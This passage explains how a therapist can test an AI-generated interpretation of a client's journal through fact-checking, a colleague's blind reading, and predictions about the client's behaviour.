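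A therapist can still verify the facts an interpretation rests on and look for journal entries that contradict it. She can then ask a colleague to read the journal without seeing the AI's summary. If he reaches the same interpretation, that is better evidence than if he had read the summary and found it plausible, although two therapists with the same training may share blind spots. If he reaches a different interpretation, they can work out whether they disagree about what happened or about how to understand it.

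An interpretation can also lead to predictions. If exhaustion explains why the client turned down the dinners, she should become more willing to see friends when she sleeps better. If she fears conflict, she may keep avoiding them. Neither outcome would be conclusive, since better sleep could also make conflict easier to face. But together with the client's own account, the outcome would give the therapist evidence that rereading could not.
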